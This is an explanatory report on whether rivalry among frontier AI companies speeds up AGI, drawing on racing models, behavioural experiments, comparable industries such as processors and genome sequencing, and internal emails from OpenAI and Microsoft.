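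Above 25%, permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, meaning at least one firm would gain by changing its plan. A leader on the threshold would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, because the leader's capability determines the danger while it stays ahead.

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm gains less by moving ahead of it. If safety advanced at 80% of the maximum speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 10%. If safety is already far behind at the start, the leader would lose so much growth and face danger for so long while waiting for it to catch up that it may race forever, even at hazard rates that would allow pacing if the initial gap were smaller.

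### Why hidden capabilities weaken restraint

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms keep new models private for a fixed time before deploying them. A model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed. With a delay of L, a firm that breaks an understanding that both will pace themselves can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival notices. If the rival then races in response, it is too late to take that lead away.

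Where both outcomes are possible, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the illustrative values above and a discount rate of 10% a year, their formula gives a longest tolerable delay of 3.5 months for a hazard rate of 3% a year, 10 months for 4% and 16 months for 5%. Pacing can therefore survive more secrecy when the firms think AI is more dangerous. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay is, and above the upper one it can hold at any delay.

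Outside evaluators who track a company's unreleased models could shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh give the research organisation METR as an example, and argue that companies can benefit from committing to such disclosure. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their older model choose their level of safety only once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to lower it. When companies can react to each other, information also lets them notice when a rival speeds up and respond.

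### How far companies go before they stop

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines how far development goes when its speed is fixed. In the model, two firms advance at the same speed and each chooses when to stop for good. The hazard rate rises or stays constant as the leading technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning money from what they have built. A firm gains from continuing as long as its profit grows by a larger percentage than the hazard rate.

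Fudenberg and Koh proved that if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the leading technology always ends up between two bounds. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress, as a monopolist would. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm would keep seeing a chance to pull ahead, so it would overestimate the profit from continuing. At the upper bound, even that overestimated profit no longer justifies the danger. Each firm also knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too.

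In one example, firms compete for shares of a market that grows with their technology. With some of the plotted values, the bounds are about 1.9 and 3.5 units of development time. If the firms instead split the market evenly regardless of what they built, both bounds would fall to 1.0.

Since the speed is fixed in this model, rivalry can't make any given capability arrive sooner. It can only lead firms to build something that a lone firm would have judged too dangerous. In the example, two rivals might build a capability that takes 3 units of development, but a lone firm never would. Comparing the dates T and T* can't describe such a case, because T*, the lone firm's date, doesn't exist.

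Slow detection removes the upper bound. If each firm learns only after a long delay that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Distrust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh supposed that each firm might be reckless and never stop. If firms think their rival is likely enough to be reckless, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

A modest improvement in transparency might do harm when companies deeply distrust each other. In one example, each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being rational. Two rational firms can still agree to stop on the same date if news that one has stopped takes 3 units of time on average to reach the other. If the average delay falls to 1 unit, the agreement fails because each firm would prefer to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. At half a unit, news travels fast enough to make stopping first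 worthwhile.

### The price of a month's delay

Gan's model is the only one of these that measures the effect of rivalry in months. It covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.

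The central quantity is V, the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole takeoff period). If V is 1% a month, each month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01.

If there are N identical companies, each company's AI accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard. A company that takes a month longer therefore makes itself safer by only V/N, and it weighs that gain against two drawbacks of the delay.

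Everything it hopes to earn arrives a month later, which costs r, the monthly discount rate.

A company that delays is also less likely to win a commercial prize that goes to the market leader. In the model, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the contest rewards speed. When N companies are level, each wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that probability by about κ(N − 1)/N². If π is the share of the industry's total value that depends on winning, the delay reduces the company's expected earnings by a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N.

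The company accepts the delay if V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

If the same companies decided together, they would count the whole reduction in hazard. They would ignore the prize, because one of them would win it however fast they all went. They would accept a month's delay whenever V ≥ r.

With three companies, r is 0.25% a month, κ is about 7.5% and π is one half. The threshold for a racing company is

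0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3% a month.

The 0.25 is ordinary discounting, which would also apply under a common rule. The 0.50 is the shared-hazard externality, (N − 1)r, which arises because each company counts only a third of the danger from its own AI. The 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. A racing company therefore requires 33 times as much added safety to accept a month's delay as the three would require if they decided together.

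| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

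Racing thus saves 51 months compared with a common rule. The companies would almost stop capability research under that rule, yet the takeoff period is less than four times as long, because compute keeps doubling every six months. If x is the percentage of compute spent on capability research and T is the takeoff period in months, Gan's formula reduces to

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x).

Halving research from 50% to 25% adds only about four months.

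Adding companies raises the threshold from 5.0% a month with two to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, because each company has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller part of the hazard. With four companies, the threshold is so high that they spend everything on capability research except the 5% reserved for safety. Five companies do the same, so adding the fifth saves no more time.

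These comparisons keep each company's compute the same when another enters, so the industry's total grows. They don't cover the case where four companies divide the chips that two would have had. They also assume that a given speed is equally dangerous for the industry however many companies there are. If each extra company instead adds its own hazard, the danger still rises with the number of companies in Gan's calculations, but they don't necessarily race harder.

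A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. By the formula above, they would finish in about 20 months instead of 18. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. According to UChicago Harris, rivals in their model should slow down when one company convincingly commits to more safety. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they may even speed up when one company slows slightly.

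### Publishing every finding

Companies could also remove the incentive to race by sharing their capability findings. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes these findings immediately, so they all work from the same frontier.

No company can then get ahead, and each company's research moves everyone's AI forward together. If one company does slightly more research, it brings the common arrival date forward and raises the common hazard, each by 1/N as much as if all the companies did so. Because the benefit and the danger shrink by the same factor, the company weighs them as the whole industry would, and the condition becomes V ≥ r. The companies settle on the same average effort as they would under a common rule, without anyone enforcing it.

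This result depends on how the model treats shared research. In the model, common research effort is the average of the companies' efforts, not their sum, so pooling findings makes no company more productive. In practice, sharing findings would spare companies some duplicated work, so publication could bring AGI forward even if it weakened the motive for racing.

Gan adds that delaying publication would restore part of the head start, that companies could keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would also read the findings. The access of foreign rivals could matter most for the six American companies, because a foreign developer that publishes nothing would gain from everything they published.

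### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Microsoft did not sign. Each company commits to having internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. At the launch, the vice president stressed that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and sets no penalties.

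The companies have begun to carry it out. Officials from the administration's AI task force met with all six, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

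The accord's four steps do not limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Gan's model, the accord therefore leaves the race unchanged, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. The same would be true if the law required the four steps.

The accord could even shorten the takeoff period. Suppose audits led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute. AI would become safer at any given speed, and the racing companies would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the compute from their customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The formula above gives a takeoff period of about 16 months, down from 18. But the model assumes companies earn no income from customers during takeoff, so it understates the cost of this switch.

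The accord may have effects that Gan's model leaves out. An auditor might persuade a board to hold back a model. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could build the trust on which restraint depends in *Racing to Ruin*. And because auditors see models before the public does, they could shorten the time a company can hide its progress from rivals. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results, so rivals may have no chance to see them and respond.

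### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took three assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the 18-month takeoff period, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies. The 69 months is the result given those assumptions.

The contest's large role also comes partly from the method. Gan assumed that racing companies spend 50% of their compute on capability research, calculated that a month is worth 8.3% at that share, and subtracted the 0.75% that discounting and the externality explain. He then chose κ so that the contest would account for the rest. He acknowledges that this largely fixes the contest's share of the threshold in advance. Any other cause of haste, such as executives doubting that the danger is real, would be counted as part of the contest.

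The resulting value of κ isn't absurd, since it implies that a company a year ahead of two rivals level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. But the result is very sensitive to κ. If κ is half as large, three racing companies take 29 months instead of 18, and if it is twice as large, they take 14.6.

The time saved depends just as heavily on the assumed danger. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Under a common rule, the companies would then spend 0.72% of their compute on capability research, which corresponds to a takeoff period of about 48 months, so racing would save 30 months instead of 51. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed 50%, because discounting and the externality alone push companies above it. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers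 report median estimates of 5% to 10%. He argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but many researchers may still put it too low for this version of the model to reproduce the 50%.

For a slowdown to help, waiting must also make AI safer. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, delay would only prolong exposure to danger, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or bound by a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume that the safety threshold rises at a steady rate whatever the firms do. But some safety research may need the most capable models, so slower frontier development could also slow the threshold's rise.

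No one has estimated any of these models from company data. The models also assume that companies are identical or nearly so, and that they agree on the size of the danger. These assumptions don't fit Microsoft, which has a stake in OpenAI, or a company whose leaders consider catastrophe very unlikely. A single company with such leaders could keep the others racing. Even if all the companies shared the fear, the 51 months would be the effect of rivalry only in comparison with a strict common rule that lets them wait as long as they like. If they could agree to a delay of no more than a year, rivalry would eliminate at most that year of delay.

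## Evidence from experiments and from other industries

Researchers can't observe how AI would have developed with fewer companies, so they have run experiments that put people into artificial races and studied older industries in which rivals entered and left. Some of this work tests assumptions behind the racing models, such as the idea that firms try hardest when none is ahead. Other studies estimate how much faster or slower an industry would have progressed with less competition.

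### People in an artificial AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company racing another to "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took a player 1 step forward and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

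Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. A player who moved unsafely against a safe rival earned 2.4 units, and the rival earned 0.6. Two unsafe players earned 2 each, and two safe players earned 1 each. But winners risked losing all their earnings to a setback at the end, while losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had moved unsafely. Three groups played with maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. At 60%, a winner who had moved unsafely in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

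The main analysis covers 338 participants and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round onwards. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and that their general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they moved unsafely. The results supported neither. Participants moved unsafely about 56% of the time at either level of risk, and those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to do so. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that players didn't behave as the original model predicted. Participants in that group moved unsafely 64% of the time.

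The payoffs may explain why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made so little difference. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a game, two players who are always safe tie and earn 59 units each. A player who makes a single unsafe move against an always-safe rival wins outright and can expect to earn about 103 units if the maximum risk is 60% and 99 units if it is 90%. One unsafe move is therefore very profitable at either level, and the maximum risk matters much more to a player who is always unsafe.

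The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. In these analyses, players tended to copy a rival's unsafe move. Players who had just moved safely had about 1.9 times the odds of moving unsafely next if their rival had just moved unsafely. The researchers had preregistered a type of regression that accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game. With that method, the figure is only 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance, so some of the apparent copying may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

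Players also took more risk when they were behind, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just moved safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This effect is statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis, the one that accounts for each player's opening move. When a player had just moved unsafely and the rival safely, being further behind was instead estimated to lower the odds of an unsafe move.

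The rules also make unsafe moves less risky for a player who is behind, because the loser keeps the extra earnings from those moves and cannot suffer a setback. A company that lost a race to AGI would not be protected from a catastrophe caused by the winner.

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population in which people imitate strategies that earn more. Some players were always safe, some were always unsafe, and others opened with either a safe or an unsafe move and then copied their rival's last move. At a maximum risk of 10%, players who were always unsafe did best. At 60%, copiers who opened with an unsafe move did best, and at 90%, copiers who opened with a safe move did best. But the model matched the real players best when earnings had only a weak influence on which strategy people imitated, so these rankings describe actual behaviour only loosely.

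The game measures people's willingness to hurry, not the speed of an industry. Participants moved unsafely 58% of the time, for an average of about 1.29 steps per round. But the rules set the extra half step for an unsafe move, so the experiment can't show how much time a real company would save by cutting corners. No group played without a rival, so it also can't show how much of the haste came from competition and how much from the higher pay for unsafe moves.

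### Whether close rivals invest more

Several of the patent-race models predict that firms invest most when they are level and close to the finish. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) ran a laboratory test of one of these models, Harris and Vickers's model of a race with several stages. Level competitors did invest more as they neared the end. But participants' investment rose with their progress in general, so the close contest may not have been the reason. Leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind. The theory also predicts that the race will come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widens, but this did not happen. Zizzo concluded that the experiment gave the theory only limited support.

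A later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found a clearer pattern, in which players made the most effort on average when they were level, less when they were ahead and the least when they were behind. Some pairs started level and others with one player ahead, and both players had complete information about the race. Players also invested more after a round in which they benefited from a spillover, which suggests that leaked ideas can keep competitors in a race. Races with a level start wasted more resources, so some of the extra effort probably produced no progress.

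Followers eased off in this experiment, whereas in Fernández Domingos and Han's game they seemed, if anything, to hurry. The cost of trying to catch up may explain the difference. A follower in a patent race pays for research and gets nothing back after losing, while an unsafe move in the AI game paid more than a safe one even for the loser. A trailing AI company faces both situations, since more compute costs money but skipping a safety test saves it, so it might cut back on both research and caution. SpaceX's decision to rent computing power to its rivals looks more like what followers did in the patent race, although the company may simply have more chips than it can use.

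These experiments used small stakes and two players at a time. They support the idea that a near-tie for the lead raises effort, but effort only partly determines when a discovery is made.

### Comparing more and less competitive industries

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues looked for the upside-down U in data from 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by firms' profit margins, treating narrower margins as a sign of tougher competition, and innovation by the number of patents British firms obtained in the United States. As competition increased, patenting first rose and then fell.

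A successful invention can raise a firm's margins, so innovation may affect this measure of competition as well as respond to competition. Aghion and colleagues therefore also used policy changes, such as privatisation and the European single market, which altered competition for reasons mostly unrelated to any one firm's inventions. *Competition and Innovation* reports support for two more of their model's predictions. The technological gap between leaders and followers was wider where competition was tougher, and the curve was steeper in industries where that gap was small.

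This result is hard to apply to Google or Anthropic. More patents do not necessarily mean that an important invention arrives sooner, and AI companies keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them. An AI company's margins may also be narrow because it is spending heavily on future models, even if it faces little competition today. Finally, an average over many industries can hide large differences among them, so it is worth looking at a single industry in detail.

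### Intel with and without AMD

Computer processors are useful for studying how competition affects innovation because their performance is easy to measure. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) covers 1993 to 2004, when Intel and its smaller rival AMD together sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers. Processor performance doubled roughly every seven quarters during that period.

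Goettler and Gordon built a model in which buyers decide when to upgrade and the two firms choose their prices and research spending. They used quarterly data on prices, quality, sales and research to estimate how much buyers valued better processors and how efficiently each firm turned research into improvements. Then they simulated the industry as if AMD had never existed.

Without AMD as a rival, Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster. At that rate, performance that took the two firms ten years to reach would have arrived about five months sooner. Rivalry therefore delayed progress, and T* − T, in the notation used for AGI, is about minus five months.

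Intel would have improved its processors faster without AMD, mainly because processors last for years. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine, so even without AMD, Intel would have had to compete with the processors it had already sold. It could have persuaded people to upgrade only by offering something clearly better. Without AMD it could also have charged about 50% more, making each upgrade more profitable. Buyers would still have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because the higher prices would have outweighed the benefit of faster progress.

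The simulated Intel monopoly spends about $1.67 billion a quarter on research, twice as much as Intel and AMD spend together when they compete, yet the industry advances only 4.2% faster. This is partly because two firms have two chances to improve the best processor, and the one behind can learn from the leader. In AI too, a large rise in spending may not bring an equally large gain in speed.

A stronger AMD would have slowed the industry further. When Goettler and Gordon replaced AMD with a second Intel, innovation fell by about 16% compared with the actual pair, because two equally good firms competed so hard on price that research became less profitable. Innovation was fastest when the weaker AMD stayed but was shut out of half the market. It rose by 4.8%, slightly more than when AMD was removed altogether.

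The near-tie between Anthropic and OpenAI may make both companies work harder, but in Goettler and Gordon's simulations a close contest also reduces the profit companies can expect from a better product. That reduction should matter less to an AI company whose investors are paying for a chance at AGI than to one that must fund its research from this year's sales.

Goettler and Gordon also found conditions that reverse their main result. If enough first-time buyers had been entering the market, Intel would have innovated more slowly alone than in competition with AMD, because it would have depended less on upgrades. Two firms also innovate faster than one if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price.

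The effect of competition also depends on spillovers. In simulations, two equally capable firms innovated faster than a monopoly when spillovers were moderate, but slower when spillovers were absent or strong. Without spillovers, a firm gave up once it fell seven steps behind (each step was an improvement of about 20%), and the leader then reduced its own research. With strong spillovers, firms had less reason to fight for the lead because they could easily regain it later.

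Frontier AI seems closer to the conditions in which competition speeds up progress. Most customers rent access to a model rather than own it, so a company that withdraws an old model doesn't have to compete with copies that customers still have. Models that people can download are an exception. Many customers are also new. How much they value quality is harder to judge. A software company may pay a lot for slightly better code, but Microsoft is pricing low on the assumption that many customers care about price.

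### Established firms and newcomers in hard disks

Google has to weigh an old product, search, against a new kind of product, AI assistants. No firm in the Intel study faced a choice like this, but hard-disk makers did repeatedly as disks became smaller. Only about half of the established makers adopted a new size, and those that did were about two years later than newcomers.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to explain the delay during the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disks between 1981 and 1998. He used data on manufacturers, prices and sales from an annual series of trade reports to estimate how readily customers switched between the two sizes, what each cost to make, and what established firms and newcomers had to spend to start making the new one. He then simulated the industry with one motive removed at a time.

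Igami attributed at least 57% of the innovation gap between established firms and newcomers to cannibalisation, or Arrow's replacement effect, in which a firm's new product takes sales from its old ones. Established firms could adopt the new size more cheaply than newcomers could enter the market, so high costs did not cause the gap.

Competition partly offset this reluctance. In the 2013 version of his paper, whose estimates differ somewhat from the published ones, Igami simulated firms that ignored their influence on rivals and so had no reason to pre-empt them. Established firms then lagged newcomers by 59% more than when he included all motives. The estimated chance that an established firm would adopt the new size peaked at 37% a year in 1988, shortly before demand took off, then fell to 1%. About a dozen firms were already making the new disks, and another could expect to earn too little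 from joining them.

Both parts of the earlier argument about Google therefore apply to the hard disk industry, although the threat of rivals was not enough to make established firms as quick as newcomers.

But Igami studied when firms began to sell a new kind of disk, not when the technology became possible. He took the industry's shared plan for future disk sizes as given. When an established maker held back, customers could still buy 3.5-inch disks from a newcomer, so the frontier might have moved at nearly the same speed even if every established firm had waited. Likewise, hesitation at Google would delay AI progress only to the extent that OpenAI and others couldn't do the same work.

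Many firms also paid separately to develop much the same product. Igami simulated a broad patent, announced in advance, that limited who could make the new disks. In the simulation, the patent cut the industry's total cost of innovation from $39.5 billion to $13.9 billion in present value. Consumers lost from weaker competition, but the savings outweighed their losses and left society as a whole 0.5% better off over the period. The calculation doesn't show how much of the duplicated spending made development faster.

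The industry later shrank from a dozen global makers to three. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, studied this consolidation between 1996 and 2016 and found a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation, in which adding rivals to an industry that already has several makes little difference. The relationship varied over time and with firms' productivity. If frontier AI followed the same pattern, losing one of six companies would probably have little effect on the pace of development, while a merger between the last two or three could have much more.

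### Early results that need more work

A discovery published early can still need years of correction. Biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins often compete to publish first, and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records how long they took and how accurate their results were. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) analysed 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

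Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition a team expected, so they used a protein's known features, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. They then compared projects with high potential, at the 90th percentile of these predictions, with projects at the 10th percentile.

High-potential projects had nearly a 10% chance of ending in a race with another team, compared with about 6% for low-potential ones. Teams finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, cutting 11% from the usual 1.8 years. But their structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on a quality index that combines the sharpness of the experimental data with measures of how well the finished structure fits.

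Hill and Stein checked whether their results arose because important proteins are harder to study or attract hastier scientists. Adjusting for the size and complexity of each structure changed the results very little. When they compared projects by the same lead scientist, the loss of quality was still about half a standard deviation, but the time saved shrank to about six weeks and was no longer statistically significant.

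Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that set out to map many kinds of protein. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they had less reason to race. High potential was associated with a smaller loss of quality in their structures than in other scientists' structures. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein varied how much competition scientists expected on a hypothetical project. Those who expected more said they would work faster and make fewer checks. The evidence that competition lowers quality is strong, but the estimate of the time saved is less certain and leaves out the work of growing protein crystals, which can take longer than any other step.

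Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimated that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Competition may therefore produce a rough structure a couple of months sooner but delay an accurate one. The same could happen with AGI if the milestone requires a system people can rely on, not just one that succeeds in a demonstration.

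The race to sequence the human genome had a similar outcome on a much larger scale. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, which owned the leading maker of sequencing machines, announced a private venture, soon named Celera, that planned to sequence the genome in three years. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, promised to greatly increase funding for its part of the public project.

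In October 1998 the public project moved its target date for the finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 and added a new goal, a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it moved the draft deadline up to the spring of 2000. Celera and the public project announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000.

The public draft lacked about a tenth of the part of the genome that contains most genes, had roughly 150,000 gaps, and often left the order of neighbouring pieces uncertain. The laboratories had put off much of the slow work of closing gaps to meet the new date. They declared the sequence finished in April 2003, when fewer than 400 gaps remained. Scientists needed until 2022 to read the last 8% or so of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the older machines couldn't handle.

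Celera does not deserve all the credit for the public project finishing in 2003 instead of 2005. In the mid-1990s John Sulston and Robert Waterston, two of the project's leading scientists, had already proposed finishing several years early by accepting slightly lower accuracy. Sequencing was also becoming cheaper. The project's 1998 target was 25 cents per finished letter of DNA, and by late 2002 the actual cost was below 10 cents. Much of the improvement came from better machines, including a new model that Perkin-Elmer's subsidiary sold to both Celera and the public laboratories.

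Even without Celera, the public project would probably have bought these machines and beaten its original date, though perhaps by less. Two years is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate of the time rivalry saved on the finished sequence. Competition also changed what the scientists tried to finish first. The public project hadn't planned a draft before Celera appeared, so it isn't possible to estimate well how much time rivalry saved on it.

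### How closely these cases resemble frontier AI

None of the cases combines the costs, the number of competitors and the flow of ideas found in frontier AI.

| Setting | Capital needed | Main rivals | Spread of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer processors | Very high | 2 | Wide, through shared licences |
| Hard disks, 1981–98 | New assembly lines for each disk size | A dozen or more | Wide, with a shared technology plan |
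| Protein structures | About $120,000 to repeat one | Usually a few small teams | Little before publication, then free |
| Human genome | Billions of dollars for the public project | 2 | Free from the public project, restricted from Celera |
| Frontier AI | Very high | 6 American companies and several foreign ones | Partial, through papers, staff moves and open models |

Processors are the closest match to AI in capital needs. Intel and AMD also learned from each other, as AI companies do, though through formal licences. But Goettler and Gordon's main result depends on customers owning their old processors for years, so the 4.2% figure isn't a reliable guide to AI, even a rough one. Their finding that the effect of competition can change direction with spillovers and customers' tastes is more useful, because both are still changing in AI.

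The hard disk industry is the best parallel for a company with an old business to protect, but newcomers could enter it far more easily than they can enter frontier AI. If few newcomers can afford the necessary data centres, established companies have less to fear from them. xAI did enter in 2023, but it was backed by one of the world's richest people. Google and Microsoft probably feel more pressure from companies already at the frontier than from potential newcomers.

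Of the fields compared here, protein research is the least like AI development in cost but the most like it in secrecy, since rival teams rarely know how far the others have got. The findings about it probably apply best to the last stage of AI development, when a company has a working model and must decide how much more testing to do. They are a poor guide to how long it takes to build a more capable model, because most of the proteins studied were within reach of any competent team.

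The genome race involved large organisations, expensive equipment and a supplier that sold to both sides, much as Nvidia sells chips to competing AI companies. But both teams knew what they had to do, and could estimate how many letters of DNA remained and how many machines they needed to read them by a given date, so spending more money sped up the work fairly predictably. AI companies can plan the size of a training run in a similar way, but they don't know what size, or which new methods, AGI will require.

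## Company records and responses to rivals' releases

Records from companies that build frontier models are more direct evidence of why they hurry than studies of processors or proteins. Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a for-profit business, and the case made public a decade of private emails and memos. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

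The emails are good evidence of motive because executives wrote them to one another at the time, but they are weaker evidence of what a company would have done without its rivals. Companies' actions after a competitor's launch help show that. A company may have built a new capability sooner, released a finished model sooner, or moved staff from research to products. Only building a capability sooner directly brings AGI closer, and moving staff out of research may delay it.

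### Why Microsoft invested in OpenAI

On June 12, 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates about how far the company trailed Google. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott admitted he had dismissed OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain (Google's other AI laboratory at the time) while they were competing over game-playing systems.

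Scott changed his mind when Microsoft tried to copy BERT-large, a Google language model. Google had published the design, but training the copy took Microsoft about six months because its computing systems were poorly suited to the job. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft began, so Scott reckoned that Google had gained a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. He was now "very, very worried" and thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied to Scott's email the same day, saying it explained why he wanted "to do this", and copied in the finance chief, Amy Hood.

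That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, according to GeekWire's report on Scott's trial testimony. Scott told the board that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that building its own programme would be slow and risky. He also wanted a customer whose demands would teach Microsoft what infrastructure to build. Microsoft announced the deal in July. Within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

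Confino (2024) credited the 2019 exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI, but earlier emails show that the company was more hesitant and was also concerned about Amazon. In January 2018, Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft get ahead, according to Channels TV's *Microsoft boss to testify on his role in OpenAI's founding* (2026). Scott doubted that AGI was close and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a "bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips that train most AI models), according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. But he also feared that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff". Competition with Google in research and with Amazon in cloud computing gave Microsoft reasons to invest.

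The deal probably brought GPT-3 forward, though perhaps not by much. OpenAI badly needed large computers. In a June 2017 email published by OpenAI (2024), its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, estimated that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. But if Microsoft had refused, OpenAI might have turned to Amazon or stayed with Google, whose cloud it was using in 2018.

Nadella testified that Microsoft also diverted scarce machines from its own AI teams to OpenAI because it couldn't build a supercomputer for each, GeekWire reported. If large runs matter as much as Sutskever thought, this may have sped up frontier development. Competition led Microsoft to concentrate its machines on one project in this case, though it usually spreads compute across more projects.

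### OpenAI and the fear of DeepMind

OpenAI began as a response to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That November, Musk argued for announcing much more than $100 million in funding to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He proposed $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. GeekWire puts his eventual contribution at $38 million to $44 million, so rivalry raised the announced sum far more than the amount he gave.

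Musk grew more anxious in his messages. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and approved higher pay to attract better researchers. Field reports in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that by December he thought OpenAI was not on a path to catch up and that making it a nonprofit might have been a mistake because the "sense of urgency is not as high". Brockman and Sutskever shared his fear that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create what they called an "AGI dictatorship".

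These fears coincided with OpenAI's decision to seek far more money than donors were likely to give. OpenAI says its research had shown by early 2017 that AGI would require billions of dollars of compute. That need would have existed without DeepMind. But in July 2017 Sutskever also proposed buying enough specialised hardware to put OpenAI "on an almost equal footing with Google". The size of the budget therefore depended partly on what AGI seemed to require and partly on what Google had, and the emails don't show how much each mattered.

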